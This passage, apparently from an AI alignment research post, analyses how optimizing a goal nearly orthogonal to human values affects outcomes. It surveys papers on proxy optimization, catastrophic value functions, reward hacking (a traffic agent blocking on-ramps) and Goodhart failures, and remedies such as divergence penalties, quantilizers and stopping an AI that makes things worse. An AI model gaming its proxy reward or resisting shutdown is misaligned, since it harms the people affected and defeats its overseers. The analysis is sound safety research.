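One commenter offers emergent misalignment as further evidence. The commenter reasons that if one or a few directions control whether a model behaves well across so many areas, a very small subspace must underlie the model's understanding of morality.

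Another commenter objects that such a direction only indicates how something rates on a scale the model has already learned. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too, but we couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction's numbers are useful only to a system that has already learned what an elephant is, and how much there is to learn about that determines how much data a learner needs.

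The first participant largely accepts this and suggests that the model's conception of goodness lies in the weights that connect the goodness direction to everything else the model has learned. A decent approximation of goodness must therefore fit into about eight gigabytes, the size an eight-billion-parameter model can occupy. That is true but not very restrictive, since eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits. The participant still expects that if we could rate all possible actions and analyse the ratings, fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance.

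This expectation is plausible and compatible with the objection, because the two commenters are measuring different things. The number of components is how many independent scores we need to rate an action, while the length of the description reflects how hard it is to work out those scores from the facts. A single score, such as the chance of winning from a chess position, can require a very long description.

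If AI goals were isotropic draws within the same ten dimensions as human values, their cosines with h would typically be around 0.32, so near-orthogonality would fail. But an AI's goals would vary within those dimensions only if it had learned the human concepts that define them. Language models learn a great deal about human concepts from text, which may be why a little fine-tuning can move them so far along an existing direction.

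Another commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck determines how complex human values are. Any effective learning algorithm has to favour simple solutions, so human values would tend to be somewhat simple even without the bottleneck. And simple reward signals in the brain can still produce complicated values, because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience. The commenter thinks human values don't use up the brain's spare capacity, but doesn't think they are particularly simple.

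The post limits its claim to evolved agents such as humans. Developers design AI systems, and no comparable pressure forces an AI's values through a few channels. If an AI has no such bottleneck, its values may be harder for us to infer and stabilize than human values. If it has one, good behaviour in one situation might generalize to others, but the values that generalize needn't be compatible with ours.

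## What a small cosine implies for outcomes when a goal is optimized

Suppose an AI's goal, however it arose, has a cosine ρ near zero with human values. How optimizing this goal affects people depends on which options the AI can reach and where the present state lies among them.

### The fraction ρ

The options again form a ball with radius R and centre c, and g and h are scaled to length 1. The AI picks c + Rg, because moving along g gains it the most for a given distance. People value that option at h·c + ρR, while their own favourite, c + Rh, is worth h·c + R to them. Optimizing g therefore gives people a fraction ρ of their greatest possible gain over the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, a random goal typically leaves people better or worse off than at the centre by about 1% of that greatest gain.

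Other sets of options can give very different results, as the thin ellipsoid did. But for a box of options, the fraction is still ρ on average if the two agents' weights are jointly Gaussian, meaning that we draw each pair (gᵢ, hᵢ) independently of the other pairs from a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. For convenience, we give each weight mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of hᵢ given gᵢ is ρgᵢ.

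In the earlier cube with d features, the AI sets feature i to the sign of gᵢ, which is worth ρ|gᵢ| to people on average. People would choose the sign of hᵢ and get |hᵢ|. Since |gᵢ| and |hᵢ| both average about 0.8, the expected totals are 0.8ρd and 0.8d, and their ratio is ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the AI sets only 53.2% of the features the way people want. If all features mattered equally, that would give people 6.4% of the greatest possible value. They get 10% because the AI's choices match theirs more often on features with large weights.

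Now suppose the AI has a single budget and spends it all on whichever of n items has the largest gᵢ. People get ρ times that maximum on average. The best item for them is worth as much on average as the AI's best item is to the AI, so the expected fraction is again ρ, but a single outcome can be far from it. Among a million items, the best is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.1, people get about 0.49 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and about 31% of the time they get less than the average item would have given them.

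### Where the present lies

These calculations measure human value relative to the average option, which may be much worse than the world as it is. Suppose the present world is better than the average option by bR, where R is the greatest possible gain over that average and b is a fraction. Optimizing g then changes human value by (ρ − b)R. If b is 0.6 and ρ is 0.01, people lose about 98% of their advantage over the average option.

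Optimizing the goal leaves people no worse off than they are now only if its cosine is at least b. Even for b = 0.1, an isotropic goal has only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of meeting this threshold in 1,000 dimensions, and about a 6 × 10⁻²⁴ chance in 10,000 dimensions. The median outcome, which Lévy's lemma does not determine, therefore depends mainly on b.

If the options include every arrangement of matter on Earth, b is probably large, because people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and hardly any arrangements supply all of these. But if the AI can make only small changes to the world, equally easily in every direction, the centre of the ball is the present and b is zero. Optimizing an unrelated goal then does little good or harm. Much of the disagreement about nearly orthogonal goals is about how much an AI could change the world.

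Even with the present at the centre, harm can build up if human value isn't a weighted sum. Suppose that moving the world a distance R in any direction lowers human value by an extra kR², because present conditions happen to suit people. The total change in human value is then ρR − kR², which is negative once R exceeds ρ/k, so with a smaller cosine ρ, the AI's changes become harmful overall at a smaller distance.

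### One missing feature out of a hundred

A cosine close to 1 doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose people give equal weight to 100 features, and the AI's goal is the same except that it omits one. The cosine is 99/√(99 × 100), or about 0.995. If the options fill a ball, people still get 99.5% of the greatest gain.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such an omission does arbitrarily large harm. The paper assumes that human utility rises continuously with every feature, that increasing any feature uses up more of a limited supply of resources, and that each feature has a minimum value. The AI maximizes a "proxy", a stand-in for human utility that rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest.

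The paper's first result is that if the world settles into a steady state, every feature left out of the AI's objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature that is in its objective.

How bad the outcome is depends on how low the floor is. The second result requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, for every u, a low enough floor makes optimizing the proxy end with utility at or below u.

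Suppose utility is the sum of the 100 features, keeping a feature at level x takes 2ˣ units of a resource, and 1,600 units are available. Utility is highest, at 400, when every feature is at 4. An AI whose goal omits the last feature lowers that feature to its floor and raises each of the other 99 by about 0.014. Utility falls to about 397 if the floor is 0, and to about −603 if the floor is −1,000. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.995 in both cases.

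Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example has much smaller losses if we take it literally. A content recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Optimizing only the first two brings each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at 0. Total utility is then 14.1 out of a possible 20, and this ratio equals the cosine, 0.707. People end up worse off only if total utility started above 14.1.

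Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because a minimum value for each feature can prevent a loss. In one example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can be negative, and the AI maximizes x alone. It ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which leaves people worse off if both features started at 3 but better off if both started at 2. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail in much the same way under such functions.

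Neth's Actual Balance condition holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When it does, optimizing the proxy eventually makes people worse off than they are now. In our example with a floor of 0, the condition holds if every feature starts at 4 but fails if every feature starts at 3.9, because the AI would then raise utility from 390 to about 397.

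I think this is the better condition, since most people want to know whether an AI would make the world worse than it is now. But Neth acknowledges that the results cover only the long run, so we can't use them to predict how soon the harm would come. They also cover only proxies that ignore some features, and a proxy could instead include every feature but give them the wrong weights.

### Catastrophic value functions

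Cross and colleagues consider proxies that omit nothing. They define an optimizer as any process that, as its power grows, concentrates probability on the states the AI values most. An AI's value function is η-catastrophic if every optimizer, starting from any distribution that gives all states some probability, eventually brings expected human value to η or below. The function is called catastrophic if η is the human value of the worst state.

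In their finite model, people and the AI score every state of the world from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the scores differ in at most a share β of states. If people don't give any state a perfect 1, a catastrophic value function can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β allows at least one wrong score, which means β is at least one divided by the number of states. If people give m states a perfect 1 and use at least three different scores, β must allow at least m + 1 wrong scores.

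The proof raises the AI's score for the worst state to 1. Cross and colleagues illustrate it with two trains approaching a junction, where an AI controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With four states, one wrong score changes the goal a lot, and the cosine after centring is about −0.13. With 20 two-way switches, there are more than a million states. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, changing one of them from 0 to 1 leaves the cosine above 0.99999, but a sufficiently powerful AI still causes the crash.

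Cross and colleagues also study an AI whose value function rises with every attribute people care about but trades the attributes off differently than people do. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic value function of this kind exists exactly when people value some efficient state at η or less. In their restaurant example, an AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

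Like the result for continuous worlds, these theorems prove only that bad value functions exist. The continuous construction adds a thin spike at the worst state, which Cross and colleagues admit isn't natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The probability of a bad outcome depends on the errors that training makes. Suppose training gives one of the four railway states, picked at random, a random score between 0 and 1. The AI then has a 2.5% chance of preferring the crash. Now suppose there are a million states, the best human score is still 0.9, and training gives random scores to 100 states picked at random. At least one of them almost certainly scores above 0.9, so the AI's favourite is effectively a random state. But if no score is wrong by more than 0.01, the AI's favourite is within 0.02 of the best state, even if every score is slightly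 wrong. A cosine averages over all states, so it is a poor measure of the largest errors, which matter most here.

### Mixing means with ends

Some small errors are easy to make. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, and an AI that learns from her choices could conclude that she enjoys vegetables. More generally, people choose things partly for their later effects, and common methods of learning rewards can count the value of those effects as part of the immediate reward.

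The paper's main example has three states. An agent goes from a common state (reward 0) through an instrumental state (reward −1) to a terminal goal with a large reward M, then returns to the common state, where it has to wait for a long time. If M is 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps, repeating this cycle earns about 0.1 per step, the best possible average.

Now suppose the learned reward for the instrumental state is 0.2 instead of −1. The AI can earn 0.2 per step by staying there permanently, so it never reaches the goal. People get −1 per step, the worst possible average, even though the cosine between the true and learned rewards is above 0.9999 after centring.

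The paper's theorem covers learned rewards that mix a fixed share of each state's long-run value into its true reward. However small that share is, the AI gets stuck in the instrumental state if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof applies only to this environment. The paper suggests that the problem also arises in other environments where rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in, but it leaves a general theorem to future work.

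### Why a measured correlation can break down

A correlation depends on how we weight the outcomes, and researchers usually measure it on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that a "base policy", such as typical human driving, encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

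In their traffic simulator, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in normal traffic. But an AI that controlled some of the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell in all four of their other environments, including one where they trained a language model on a learned model of human preferences.

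*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains such failures geometrically. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's expected reward is its inner product with the reward vector. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face.

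We can work out when this starts to hurt people. Let n be the unit vector pointing straight out of the face. Before the policy reaches the face, each unit of movement along g changes the true reward by ρ. The face then blocks the part of g along n, and the change becomes

ρ − (g·n)(h·n).

This is negative if both goals push against the face strongly enough. For ρ = 0.01, a cosine above 0.1 between each goal and n is enough.

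A limited budget is a face of this kind. Suppose there are 100 goods that each use the same share of a budget, and people want the first 50 while the AI is optimizing for the other 50. The two weight vectors are exactly orthogonal, and the AI's production takes nothing from people while resources are plentiful. Once the budget runs out, g·n and h·n are both about 0.71 and the formula gives −0.5. Along this face, the two goals are exact opposites, because the AI can get more only by leaving people with less. This is probably the best geometric reason to expect an unrelated goal to be destructive.

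Karwowski and colleagues also tested how often true reward first rises and then falls as training on a proxy continues. They drew pairs of random reward functions in several types of small environment and mixed each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various angles to the true reward. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of experiments. When the angle passes a critical value, the best policy for the proxy jumps to a different corner of the solid.

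Large, rare errors can also break the correlation between a proxy and the true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. Suppose that V and X are independent and we select options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as we raise the threshold. The earlier calculation with a budget and a million Gaussian items is an example, where a longer list gives people more.

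The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than V's, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average over all options.

Large errors may barely affect the correlation if they are rare. Suppose the true value V has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals V except in one option in a million, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100. The correlation between the proxy and V is 0.995. Among a billion options, the best has a true value of about 6. The option with the highest proxy value is almost certainly one of the thousand or so with errors, and its average true value is about 0.03.

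Whether the error is independent of the true value V also matters. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.52. But the highest proxy values come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, so the average true value again tends to zero as the proxy value rises.

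They examined two models that score language models' answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they think errors in such models probably aren't independent of true value. They also couldn't search all possible texts for extreme scores.

### What limited optimization changes

One remedy is to keep the AI close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy departs from the base policy by D, the χ² divergence. For every situation and action, we take the relative change in how often it occurs, square it, and average the squares using the base policy's frequencies. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let P be the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. They prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

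(P − √((1 − r²)D)) / r,

provided that the policy does nothing the base policy never does.

For a given divergence D, the AI's proxy gain P can't exceed √D, and this bound guarantees an improvement only if P is more than √(1 − r²) times that limit. The threshold is 87% of the limit for r = 0.5 and 99.995% for r = 0.01, so the bound gives almost no guarantee for a nearly orthogonal proxy.

But limiting D also changes the baseline for measuring gains to ordinary behaviour. Suitably weighted, the relative changes that a limit on D allows form a ball centred on the base policy. If the ball is small and the AI can reach every point in it, optimizing the proxy yields a fraction r of the greatest possible gain. Optimizing an unrelated goal then does almost no harm. Real environments don't let an AI reach every point, so this is only a rough guide.

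In the traffic simulator, adding a penalty based on this divergence improved the true reward to −1.15, compared with −2.28 for the base policy. But this result is for the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward, which designers usually can't measure.

Developers of language models more often use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero. These policies very rarely produce outputs whose proxy reward enormously exceeds their true value, and those outputs raise the average. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the base policy and not much worse.

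Other remedies depend on people intervening. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired proxies aren't hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an AI can be beneficial if it keeps the omitted features constant, or if people regularly update its proxy. Neth objects to both remedies on the grounds that people use proxies precisely because they can't measure everything they care about. A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This still requires people to notice the decline, and the AI to let them switch it off.

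Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, AI systems that pick at random from the top share q of options instead of taking the best one. This makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it would be under random choice. With q = 1%, a disaster with a one in a million chance under random choice has at most a one in 10,000 chance. In the example with rare large errors, such a quantilizer would give people about 2.7 on average, compared with 0.03 under full optimization.

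A quantilizer helps people much less if its goal is nearly orthogonal to theirs. With jointly Gaussian values, ρ = 0.01 and q = 1%, the average human gain is only about 0.03 standard deviations, so people do little better than they would with a random option. That is tolerable if the options are things people already do, but probably fatal if they are arbitrary arrangements of matter.
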